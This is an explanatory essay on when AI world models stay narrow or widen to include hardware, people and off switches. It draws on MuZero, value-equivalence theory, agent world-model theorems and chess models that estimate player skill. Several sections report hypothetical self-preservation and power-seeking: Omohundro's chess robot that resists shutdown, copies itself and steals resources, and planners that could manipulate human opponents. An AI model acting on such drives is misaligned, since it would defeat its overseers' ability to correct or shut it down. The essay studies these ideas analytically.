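# Narrow AI world models and what makes them widen

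## What a narrow world model is, and what it means for one to widen

A chess engine is a program that searches through possible moves and picks a good one. The best engines beat every human player. They compute with squares, pieces, legal moves and scores for positions. Nothing in the search represents the opponent, the computer that runs the engine, the electricity supply or the company that wrote the program. An engine may have a setting for how much memory it can use, but that memory isn't part of any position in the search, and no move changes it.

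Such an engine has a narrow world model. Many AI systems that predict protein shapes or forecast the weather also have one, at least at first. Some of these models stay within their original domain, while others come to represent people, equipment or institutions as well, and that affects which plans a system can form.

### World models, ontologies and narrowness

A world model is the part of a system that represents the state of its surroundings and how they change. Programmers can build one in, as they do with the rules of chess in a chess engine, or the system can learn one from data. The survey *World Models* (2026) also requires the model to capture how the surroundings respond to an agent's actions. According to the survey, a world model has to represent only as much of the world as useful prediction and control require, which is very little for a board game.

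A model's ontology is the set of variables and kinds of things it distinguishes. A narrow (or domain-restricted) model is a world model whose ontology covers one limited domain, however well it performs there. A model widens when it starts to represent kinds of things outside its original domain. For example, a chess program that starts to estimate how tired its opponent is has widened a little, though only toward representing people. Learning a thousand new openings would not widen it, because openings are part of chess.

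A system that is narrow in this sense can still be strong, as the chess engine shows, and it can also plan. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) counts a system as an "agentic planner" if it has objectives, uses a model of the world to make plans for reaching them, and then carries those plans out. Thermostats and balls rolling downhill don't meet this definition, but MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves, does. So do the Go program AlphaGo and, as far as Carlsmith can tell, various self-driving cars.

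Carlsmith treats breadth as a separate property from planning and calls it "strategic awareness". A planner has it if the models it plans with are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment. As a rough test, it should be able to use those models to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo fails because "its models are limited to the Go board", and Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too. A system can therefore have considerable planning ability and almost no strategic awareness.

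A world model can be broad even when it is used narrowly. A language model such as ChatGPT can play chess, and during a game it may print nothing but moves. But its training text was full of references to people, computers and off switches, and whatever it learned about them is still there while it plays. Someone who saw only the moves might mistake it for an ordinary chess engine. Carlsmith's report makes the related point that even a text predictor with sophisticated models of the world wouldn't count as strategically aware unless it used them to generate plans.

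### Four grades of representing a thing

An AI system can represent something, such as its own hardware, more or less fully. It helps to distinguish four degrees of representation.

| Grade | What the model has | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Information about the thing that someone can read out of the model's internal states, whether or not the model uses it | A simple classifier recovers the information from those states |
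| Working variable | An internal representation of the thing that changes the model's outputs when it is changed | Altering the representation alters the output as expected |
| Controllable variable | A working variable that the model predicts its own actions can affect | The predicted value shifts with the action under consideration |
| Self-representation | A representation of the thing as the system itself, or as its own | The system treats its own machine differently from an identical one |

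Take a computer that plays Go and slows its processor whenever the supply voltage sags. The program keeps a count of positions examined per second, for its log file. That count falls with the voltage, so an engineer could estimate the state of the power supply from it. This is a trace, and the program's moves do not depend on it. Now suppose the programmers let the count set the depth of the search. Changing the stored number changes the moves, and the program has a working variable for the power supply, if a crude one. (The test has to change the number and leave the real supply alone. Pulling out the plug changes the output of every program there is.)

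The variable becomes controllable if the program can also predict that one of its own actions, such as dimming the screen, will bring the voltage back up. Even then, the program may not represent the power supply as its own. Suppose it manages power for forty computers and runs on the ninth, but nothing in its model marks the ninth as the one it runs on. It could correctly predict the effect of every switch in the room and still cut the ninth computer's supply to save electricity, ending its own game. A model that did mark the ninth computer this way would have reached self-representation. The grades don't form a strict sequence, since a program might mark a power supply as its own but have no action that affects it. An agent that models itself also faces the difficulty that the thing it models contains the model.

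The lower two grades resemble distinctions already in the literature. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation" and sorted the uses into three levels: a state carries information, it carries useful information in a usable format, or the system actually uses it. The first level is so permissive that, as they note, a person's heart rate represents the person's excitement. Other philosophers count something as a representation only if the system uses it. The philosopher Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, requires that a system use the information to perform a particular task. That paper objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general. The task matters for widening because a variable that has no effect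 when a model plays chess may have one when the same model runs a laboratory.

### What probes and interventions can show

Behaviour alone tells us little about whether a network contains a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe without containing anything we would call a model. They therefore base their definition on the network's internal states. They split the network into a first part, f₁, which turns the input into internal states, and a second part, f₂, which turns those states into an output. The input is an observation, α(w), of a world in state w. The internal states contain a world model if a simple function g can read off them a simplified description φ of that world, so that g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every w.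 In practice the equality holds only approximately, and "simple" often means linear.

A probe, the experimental version of g, is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states to test what information they hold. To look for the power supply in the Go program, a researcher would record internal states and the voltage over many games, train the classifier to predict the voltage from some of the recordings, and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the states hold a trace of the voltage, but not that the program depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing. Neural networks often hold information they don't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) cites language models that encode grammatical properties their training task did not require.

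Even the trace may not come from the model, because the raw input may already contain it. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function could read it straight from the input. In their example from dynamical systems, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings from a single instrument contains, under mild conditions, a faithful image of a system with n dimensions. A probe that finds the whole system inside a network trained on such readings may therefore have found only what was in the input. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Baker and colleagues note that the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but not in a form that a linear classifier can recover.

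An intervention, a deliberate change to a model's internal states or inputs, can test whether the model uses a piece of information it represents. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which Alec Radford's group trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote hostile reviews when the researchers held the neuron at zero and friendly ones when they held it at one, which showed that it was using a variable for the writer's mood.

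Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran both methods on one network and found that they disagree. They trained an image model, which cuts each picture into patches, to count up to ten black shapes without mistakes. Then they copied internal states between runs on pictures that differed by one object. In the middle layers, copying the state of a single shape from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changed the answer from one to two, although probes recovered the count from those states poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the states did not change the answer. The pattern held across 20 pairs of pictures. A researcher using only probes would therefore have looked in the wrong layers for the count the model uses to answer.

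Interventions can also mislead. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions often push a network into states it never reaches normally. Suppose its natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of a state at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of a state at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. This is often harmless, because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. But it can also activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the output may then match the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason. Interventions can also understate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues describe networks in which later components partly compensate for one that researchers have removed, so the removed component seems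 to matter less than it does.

Neither method, as ordinarily used, tests for the upper two grades. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, though they would like testable criteria for them. So finding a working variable for the power supply does not show whether the model predicts that it could affect the power supply.

### The chess program and its off switch

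The upper grades matter because a planner can deliberately protect itself or gather resources only if its model includes the relevant variables. To plan around a shutdown, it needs a model that includes a variable for being shut down and predicts that some action would change that variable.

Much of the argument about this has used chess as its example. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, describes a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. The robot would judge shutdown a very bad outcome because it could play no more chess, and it would want extra energy and matter because they help with almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reports that Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this reasoning to friends. But the talk assumes a system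 that acts in the world, can model the future effects of its actions, and is driven to model itself. Such a robot's world model already includes its off switch as a variable it can control, while a chess engine has no variable for the switch.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects to the idea of such drives on the grounds that a chess program's goals have meaning only relative to the search space its designers gave it. A strategy outside that space is therefore impossible by definition. The post grants that this changes if designers widen the space. It adds that if they teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised when the drone kills its opponent.

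The same dispute has run for years on the forum LessWrong. The post *Against Instrumental Convergence* attacks the idea that sufficiently intelligent agents, whatever their goals, would all tend towards subgoals such as staying on and acquiring resources. Its author argued in the comments that a chess program can imagine winning and search for ways to win, yet never try to drug its opponent, because it searches only chess moves. Gram Stone replied that convergence would still occur within chess, where a subplan that served many other plans would keep turning up, and that the dangerous programs are those with an "ontology of nature" instead of an ontology of chess. The post's author doubted that believers in the thesis would accept this, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that converts the Earth into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

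The author also argued that training would probably keep AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, from learning to seek more computing power. If a random change made it try, the attempt would not help it win its simulated games, so the modified version would probably lose to the original and training would discard it. This is a good reason to expect that training on games alone will not widen a game model to include hardware. It does not give the same assurance about systems whose training rewards success in the real world, and the author conceded that confining the search "isn't very reliable" as a safety measure for such systems.

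In reply to a later thread, *Chess bots do not have goals*, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for warning about advanced AI, said they had never heard a colleague claim that enough optimisation would make a chess bot dangerous. The two sides therefore barely differ on actual chess engines, but they disagree about why these are safe. The staff member credits the small set of possible outputs, which a person could list and check in advance, while the thread's author credits the narrowness of the training. These explanations have different implications for a broad model that may output only chess moves. Each move is harmless by itself, but a model that represents its human opponent could choose among legal moves for their effect on that person, even with a small set of outputs. A model with a narrow ontology could not do this, because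 it would not represent the person.

Widening would also leave the program's new goal unclear. The thread's author observes that many goals look like "trying to win" among legal moves, but few of them still do in the wider world. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had treated this as a technical problem. If an agent's goal is a function U on the states of an old ontology, and a map φ takes states of the new ontology back to the old, then U(φ(s)) scores each new state s. De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions and then learns that there are five. The best map found by a simple search matched the ends to the ends and split the middle position about evenly, so the goal stayed at the right-hand end. But the two corridors are much more alike than a chessboard and a room containing a chessboard,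 a computer and a person. De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large ontologies.

### Using a thing without representing it

A system can exploit its surroundings without having a model of them. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, tested each circuit in hardware and kept the better ones. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, at 25 kilohertz. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, which held steady for the two milliseconds of each measurement. The tracks of the circuit board served as an aerial.

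Some of the working oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, apparently because of tiny disturbances in their voltage supply.

The radio circuits nearly meet the table's criteria for having a working variable for the PCs, since a voltage inside them follows the PCs' signals and drives the output. But the circuits have no world model that could contain such a variable, because nothing in them predicts what a PC will do next or what would happen if it were switched off. Evolution found the radio signals by trial and error, without any planning by the circuits. So even if a system depends on its hardware or benefits from it, that is poor evidence that its model has widened to include hardware.

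Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio, because its programmer must specify beforehand how the circuit and its environment can interact. Similarly, a chess program that learns only from simulated games has no signals from nearby PCs to pick up during training, provided that nothing about the hardware affects its score.

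## MuZero: a planner that models only what predicts its reward

MuZero is a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that learned to play Go, chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and 57 Atari video games. It picks moves by looking ahead, as a chess engine does, but it starts without the rules and has to learn a model of each game by playing. The model is trained to predict only how many points an action will score, how good a position is, and which action to take. It can leave out anything that doesn't help with those predictions.

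That makes MuZero a good case for asking what would make a planner model things outside its game. The computer's power supply is a convenient test because it isn't part of the game, but a planner might do better if it took the supply into account.

### How MuZero plans and learns

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, gets the rules from its programmers. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three things AlphaZero uses them for: working out the position after a move, determining which moves are legal, and recognising the end of a game. MuZero replaces the rules in all three with a learned model made of three neural networks.

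The representation function, h, turns the program's observations so far into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and returns a policy (a probability for each action) and a value (the expected future score): (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

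Suppose it is MuZero's turn in a game of chess. It feeds the last 100 positions into h (it needs that many to predict draws correctly) and gets a hidden state, which becomes the root of a search tree. It then walks down the tree, at each state taking the action a with the highest score

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average value found so far after that action, P is the probability that the policy gives it, N(s) is the number of visits to all actions from the state, N(s, a) is the number of visits to this one, and c is a factor that grows slowly. The second term favours actions that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried. When the walk reaches an action whose resulting state hasn't been computed yet, g computes that state and f evaluates it. The program then uses the new value to update the averages along the path, and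 starts again from the root. After 800 walks in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, it picks a real move, favouring the one it visited most.

MuZero uses the real chessboard only at the root of its search, where it checks which moves are legal. Deeper in the tree, it can consider illegal moves, though the policy soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games. The search can also continue past checkmate. Training treats the end of a game as a state that never changes, so the predicted value should stay the same from then on.

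To train the networks, MuZero plays games, stores them, and later picks positions from the store. From each position it runs the model forward for K = 5 steps along the actions that were really taken, and compares its predictions with what happened:

loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖², for k from 0 to K.

The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed reward u. MuZero omits this term for board games, which give no reward before the end. The second compares the predicted value with z. In a board game, z is the final result. In Atari, it is the reward over the next ten steps plus an estimate of the reward after that. The third compares the predicted policy with π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move, so the policy network learns to imitate the search. The last term keeps the networks' weights θ small.

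MuZero's training loss has no term that compares a hidden state with the actual next position or screen, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct its observations, and a hidden state needn't resemble a board. Even so, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and beat the best earlier Atari program in 42 of the 57 games. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) examines when learning a model without reconstructing observations provably works in simple linear systems.

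### Value equivalence

The idea that a model may be wrong about everything except rewards and values has a formal version. Let π be a policy and v any function that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman operator of π turns v into a new function,

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

which is the expected reward for the next action A plus the expected value of the next state S′, discounted by a factor γ. The real environment gives one such operator for each policy, and a model gives another, T̃_π. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

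How much a model may omit depends on these sets of policies and functions. If they contain only one of each, many models qualify, and each addition rules some out. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, five sufficiently different policies and 20 independent functions leave only the true model.

A year later, the group's *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) introduced a looser condition that fits planning better. It requires only that each policy in Π have the same value in the model as in the environment, ṽ_π = v_π. Several models can meet this condition even if Π contains every policy, and planning perfectly with any of them gives the best possible behaviour in the real environment. In a small test with four connected rooms, one such model let the agent move diagonally, which the real environment forbids. The model's errors cancelled out, so every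 policy still had the right value.

The 2021 paper also proves that a model need not represent irrelevant parts of the state accurately. If the state has two parts, (x, y), and the value depends only on x, so that v_π(x, y) = v_π(x) for every policy in Π, then the model can give y any behaviour. For example, if y is the background of a video game, the model can freeze it, scramble it or ignore it.

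MuZero's training only approximates this. Grimm and colleagues show that reducing a simplified version of the loss also reduces the error in the model's values, but only for the policy the agent currently follows. Perfect planning is guaranteed only if the values are correct for every deterministic policy, including ones the agent has never tried.

### A power supply that the model can leave out

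Suppose MuZero plays a board game on a computer whose power supply has a 1% chance of failing each turn, whatever anyone does. A win scores 1, and a power failure ends the game with a score of 0. The chance that the power lasts n turns is 0.99ⁿ, so an otherwise certain win is worth about 0.82 (0.99²⁰) if it takes 20 turns and about 0.61 (0.99⁵⁰) if it takes 50.

The program can learn these values without learning anything about electricity. Some of its stored games are cut off early with a score of 0, long games more often than short ones, and the value network learns the average scores. The program therefore prefers short wins and will take some risk to get them. An attack that wins in 20 turns four times out of five, and otherwise leads to a draw worth 0, has a value of 0.8 × 0.82, or about 0.65, which is higher than the value of the certain win in 50 turns.

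A program with a perfect power supply would choose the same moves if its designers had set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so someone watching could not tell from the moves that this program is worried about a power cut. In the notation above, x is the position on the board and y is the condition of the power supply, including its age, its temperature and the state of the wiring. As long as the game is running, the value depends on x alone, so the model can drop y. The learned values do reflect the supply's average reliability, since an engineer who knew that the game gave no other reason to hurry could work out the 1% from them, but they don't represent the supply's condition on a given evening.

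MuZero's actual scoring counts a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, so a power cut is as good as a draw. A certain loss counts for less the later it comes, about −0.82 after 20 turns and about −0.61 after 50. The program would therefore learn to hurry when it is winning and to drag out games it is losing, still without any variable for power.

These figures depend on training finding the correct values, which random events make harder. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it returns a single next state even when several are possible. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) found that a deterministic model can be enough for accurate values, but that MuZero's loss, as normally used, doesn't always lead to the correct model and values. *λ-models* (2023) likewise proves that training the model and values together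 as MuZero does gives a biased answer in random environments. A real MuZero might therefore produce somewhat different numbers from 0.82 and 0.61.

### When the charge level matters

In a modified version of the example, the computer runs on a battery, and a display beside the board shows whether the battery is charged or low. The power fails with probability 1% a turn while the battery is low, and never while it is charged. The program also gets a new move, recharging, which uses up a turn and keeps the battery charged for the rest of the game. Suppose the program has a forced win in 50 turns, but wasting a turn gives the opponent a 5% chance of a draw. The values are then as follows.

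| Battery | Value of playing on | Value of recharging first |
|---|---|---|
| Charged | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Low | 0.61 | 0.94 |

(The last figure is 0.99 × 0.95, because the power can still fail during the turn spent recharging.)

The better move depends on the charge. A model with no variable for charge treats the two rows as identical, so it ranks the moves the same way in both and gets the ranking wrong in one. The value now depends on y as well as x, so no model that ignores y is value equivalent to the environment. If a planner trains on this game for long enough and tries both moves, training favors representing the charge.

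In terms of the four grades, the charge becomes a controllable variable, so the model has widened a little. But it hasn't reached self-representation, because the program can treat the charge as just a number that affects the score, like the fuel gauge in a racing game. The program also doesn't need to represent a power station or the person who pays the electricity bill.

Either change has an effect on its own. If only the display were added, a good planner would hurry when the battery was low, so the charge would be a working variable that it couldn't control. With just the recharging move, the planner could track the charge by remembering whether it had recharged. MuZero's inputs allow this kind of memory in Atari games, where they include the last 32 actions.

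Real controllers do get such displays. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a drone network as an example of where MuZero's method could apply, and lists battery levels among the possible inputs to the representation function, along with the drones' positions and the packet loss rate. A drone that runs out of charge can't finish its job, so a value-equivalent model of that task would normally have to include the battery.

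Some later planners are also trained in ways that make them less likely to leave things out. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes one that searches as MuZero does but divides its hidden state into slots for separate objects. Its training includes a term for predicting the next state, along with the terms for reward, policy and value. The added term can train a model to track a charge display even in a game where the charge affects nothing, though the planner may not use that information.

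### What researchers found in MuZero's model

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how close MuZero's model comes to the ideal of value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. None of the tasks involved chance. For many states, they took a sequence of actions, added up the rewards the real environment would give, and compared the sum with the model's prediction.

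MuZero's predictions were nearly perfect over one or two steps, but the errors grew over longer sequences, even for the agent's own policy, which had produced the training data. He et al. conclude that the models can't be fully value equivalent.

The errors also grew as the actions became less familiar. In all three tasks, among all possible short action sequences, the model was most accurate about those the agent was likely to choose and least accurate about those it was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. This effect was weaker in Breakout, where the sequences were five steps long instead of ten.

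To see how this affects planning, the researchers ran the search without the policy and value networks, leaving only the learned dynamics. The unguided search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout, and did much worse on the cart and pole than the same search with the true rules. With the policy's guidance, the search did much better on the two control tasks, probably because the policy keeps it among familiar actions, where the model is accurate.

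A program that has hardly ever recharged has little data on what recharging does, and its policy gives the move a low probability, so the search seldom explores it. The training pressure to represent the charge comes from games in which the program tried the move. A trained agent therefore may not represent a variable even if doing so would be useful.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) investigated what the hidden states contain by adding a decoder, a fourth network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. They trained it together with the other three networks on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the board games, the decoded pictures showed the stones accurately. In the Atari games, the outlines were mostly right, but small moving objects were reproduced poorly. The ball was missing in Breakout, and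 the ghosts were blurred in Ms. Pacman.

These pictures can overstate or understate what MuZero represents. Training with a decoder rewards the model for keeping visual detail, which MuZero's usual training does not, so a clear picture doesn't prove that an ordinary MuZero would have kept the same detail. Adding the decoder changed playing strength only modestly. Although the ball is missing, the agent almost certainly had some information about it, because it scored about 359 points at Breakout, where the human testers in the original MuZero paper averaged about 30. The ball is only a few pixels wide, so omitting it adds little to the decoder's error.

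When Guei and colleagues ran the models forward without fresh observations, errors built up in every game. The board-game models were more accurate, and their decoded positions stayed close to actual play from the first move to the last. The Atari models became inaccurate after about five steps, the number used in training. Search compensated for some of this error. In Go, averaging the values of many predicted states cancelled part of it, because some values were too high and others too low. Very large searches improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of walks per move.

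The researchers also looked inside a Gomoku search tree. It contained impossible positions, such as one with a stone placed on an occupied point, and others that continued after somebody had won. The decoded pictures of these positions were blurred, yet the predicted values still matched the real result for about ten moves past the end of the game. For MuZero's planning, predicting who won matters far more than representing the board after the game is over.

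Neither study looked in the hidden states for anything from outside the games, and neither found any. Other researchers have found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, but these are also about the board.

### Broader goals require a better model

MuZero pursues a single goal in each game, to score as much as possible. An agent that can pursue many different goals can leave less out of its world model, and there are theorems about how much less.

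*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives a goal and acts. The simplest goals are to reach some state eventually or on the next step. Longer goals string these together ("find the key, then open the door") or offer alternatives ("repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault"). The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals the agent must complete in order. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent reaches a goal half the time, this agent must reach it at least 45% of the time.

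Suppose that the agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth n. Then its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by having the agent bet on an action that leads to a certain state with unknown probability P. The action is tried 100 times, and the agent chooses between two goals. It can press button A first and then need the action to succeed at most k times, or press button B first and then need more than k successes. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. If P is 0.3, the action will succeed about 30 times, so the agent presses B when k is well below 30 and A when k is well above it. An examiner can infer P by varying k and seeing where the agent switches buttons, without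 looking inside the agent.

The result applies only to long-range goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if every goal must be met immediately after the first action, an agent can be optimal even though its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. They note that their main theorem shows that the agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

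They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, so none met the theorem's standard. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem's error bound can be too loose to show that an agent models rare events. For a power supply that fails 1% of the time and an agent with n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the formula allows an error of about 0.014, which is larger than the failure probability itself. So this very capable agent could treat the power supply as perfect without contradicting the theorem. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 would require an n of about 20,000.

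A later paper gets a tighter result by giving up on covering everything at once. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, first prove that a deterministic agent which acts on the current state alone, and is less than perfect, can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit on all goals as the goals get deeper. Somewhere there is a goal long enough to defeat it. They therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition and no other. If the agent has a failure rate of at most δ on those goals, with δ below one half, then

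|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For small δ, this is an error of O(1/n) + O(δ), where δ is the failure rate. The O(1/n) part comes from the choice of bets. In each bet, the agent picks between exactly r successes in n tries and exactly r + 1. The second outcome is more likely when P is above (r + 1)/(n + 1), so the full set of bets divides the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal steps, and the agent's answers show which step contains P. The O(δ) part doesn't shrink with n, so with δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5 it stays at about 0.03 however deep the goals are.

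For the power supply, with n = 100 and δ = 0.01 as before, the new bound is about 0.005. An agent that passed would have to estimate the risk at between roughly 0.5% and 1.5%, and could no longer ignore it. The agent needs this accuracy only for transitions on which it performs well, and may be badly wrong about the rest. In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, an agent in a maze of 625 cells reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at transitions that had passed the test. When the task used a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, the agent often went round in circles.

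To certify that the agent is right about a transition, the examiner must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. This requirement is reasonable in a simulator, where the examiner can look up the probability, but it makes the test much less useful for finding out whether an agent has learned something its operators don't know.

### Why the environment need not contain the computer

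In both papers, "the environment" is a mathematical object that consists of a list of states, a list of actions and a table of transition probabilities. The person applying the theorem chooses what to include. If the states are chess positions, an agent that can reliably reach all sorts of chess positions in all sorts of orders must have an accurate model of how chess positions change. The theorem gives no information about whether the agent models the computer it runs on, because no state describes the computer and no goal involves it. The theorems therefore don't imply that every sufficiently capable agent must model the whole world, including its own hardware.

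Both papers make assumptions that widen the gap: the list of states is finite, the agent sees the full state, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A final shutdown violates the last assumption because no action leads back from it. If someone always restarts the machine, "off" can be a state like any other and the theorems can apply, but only because someone has included "off" in the list of states.

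*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumption that the agent sees the full state, and allows agents that act partly at random. This extends the theorem to hidden things, such as a battery inside a case, only because the goals in the proof still refer to the true states, including ones the agent can't see. An agent may therefore reach a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the extreme case, where every state looks the same, it doesn't need to know anything about that world.

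Adding goals therefore makes a model more accurate about the states already on the list, but doesn't add new ones. Value equivalence has the same limit, because adding policies and functions eventually forces the model to match the environment, but only as someone has defined it. Hardware gets onto the list when it affects what the agent's designers score or ask for, as the battery did once the recharging move existed. An agent whose goals included keeping a room full of servers running would have to model power supplies quite well.

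In chess, the transition probabilities reflect one thing outside the board, how the opponent plays, because the next position an agent faces depends on the opponent's reply. Against a human, an agent that met the theorem's standard would need an accurate model of that person's choices, at least as odds for each position. If the person gets tired and starts to blunder, those odds change, which breaks the assumption that they are fixed, unless the states also include how tired the person is.

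## Chess models trained on human games, which learn about the players

A chess program can learn from its own games or from games people have played. The rules are the same in both, but human games also contain human mistakes, which have patterns. Beginners overlook things that masters see, and almost everyone plays worse with five seconds left on the clock. A network trained to predict human moves will predict them better if it represents these differences, so it can learn about the players as well as the game.

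### AlphaZero: chess concepts without chess players

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it trained on no human moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in its network. They used positions from 100,000 archived games to train linear probes to recover each concept from each layer. Some concepts came from the scoring formula of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Another 116 were mostly simpler, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

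Probes found many of these concepts in the network. A probe halfway through its 20 layers could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network works out some of the opponent's options before any search begins. McGrath and colleagues note that their probes measure only correlation, so the results show that the network contains information about these concepts, but not that it uses that information.

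This model represents the opponent as a set of possible moves and their consequences. It doesn't represent the opponent's level of skill, because in self-play the same network chooses the moves for both sides, so a variable for whether the opponent was weaker would have barely changed.

### A network that estimates skill from the moves

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks of the kind used for language models on 16 million human games from the chess website Lichess. The networks had 25 million and 50 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each game was a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks' only task was to predict the next character. They received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about the players. The larger network still learned to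 make legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 games in a random sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't just repeating memorized games.

Karvonen first checked whether the network tracks the board. The best set of probes, one for each square, correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for probes on a network of the same size with random weights. Karvonen then erased a piece the network was about to move from its internal states, without changing the text of the game. The share of the network's moves that would be legal without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92%. The network therefore uses its internal board to choose moves.

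The next test was whether the network represented the players' skill. Lichess gives each player a rating similar to Elo, the standard measure of chess strength, which rises with wins and falls with losses. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three quarters of the time. Between turns 25 and 35, a probe on the trained network could estimate White's rating with an average error of 150 points, but the error for a probe on an untrained network was only 215. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so even a poor guess was usually close.

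Karvonen therefore simplified the probe's task to distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network and 69.3% on the untrained one. (Even the untrained network allowed better-than-chance guesses because the moves contain clues about skill, some of which survive random processing.) The probe would probably do worse on typical players, since the test left out everyone between those ratings. But the 21-percentage-point gap shows that training made information about skill much easier to read from the network.

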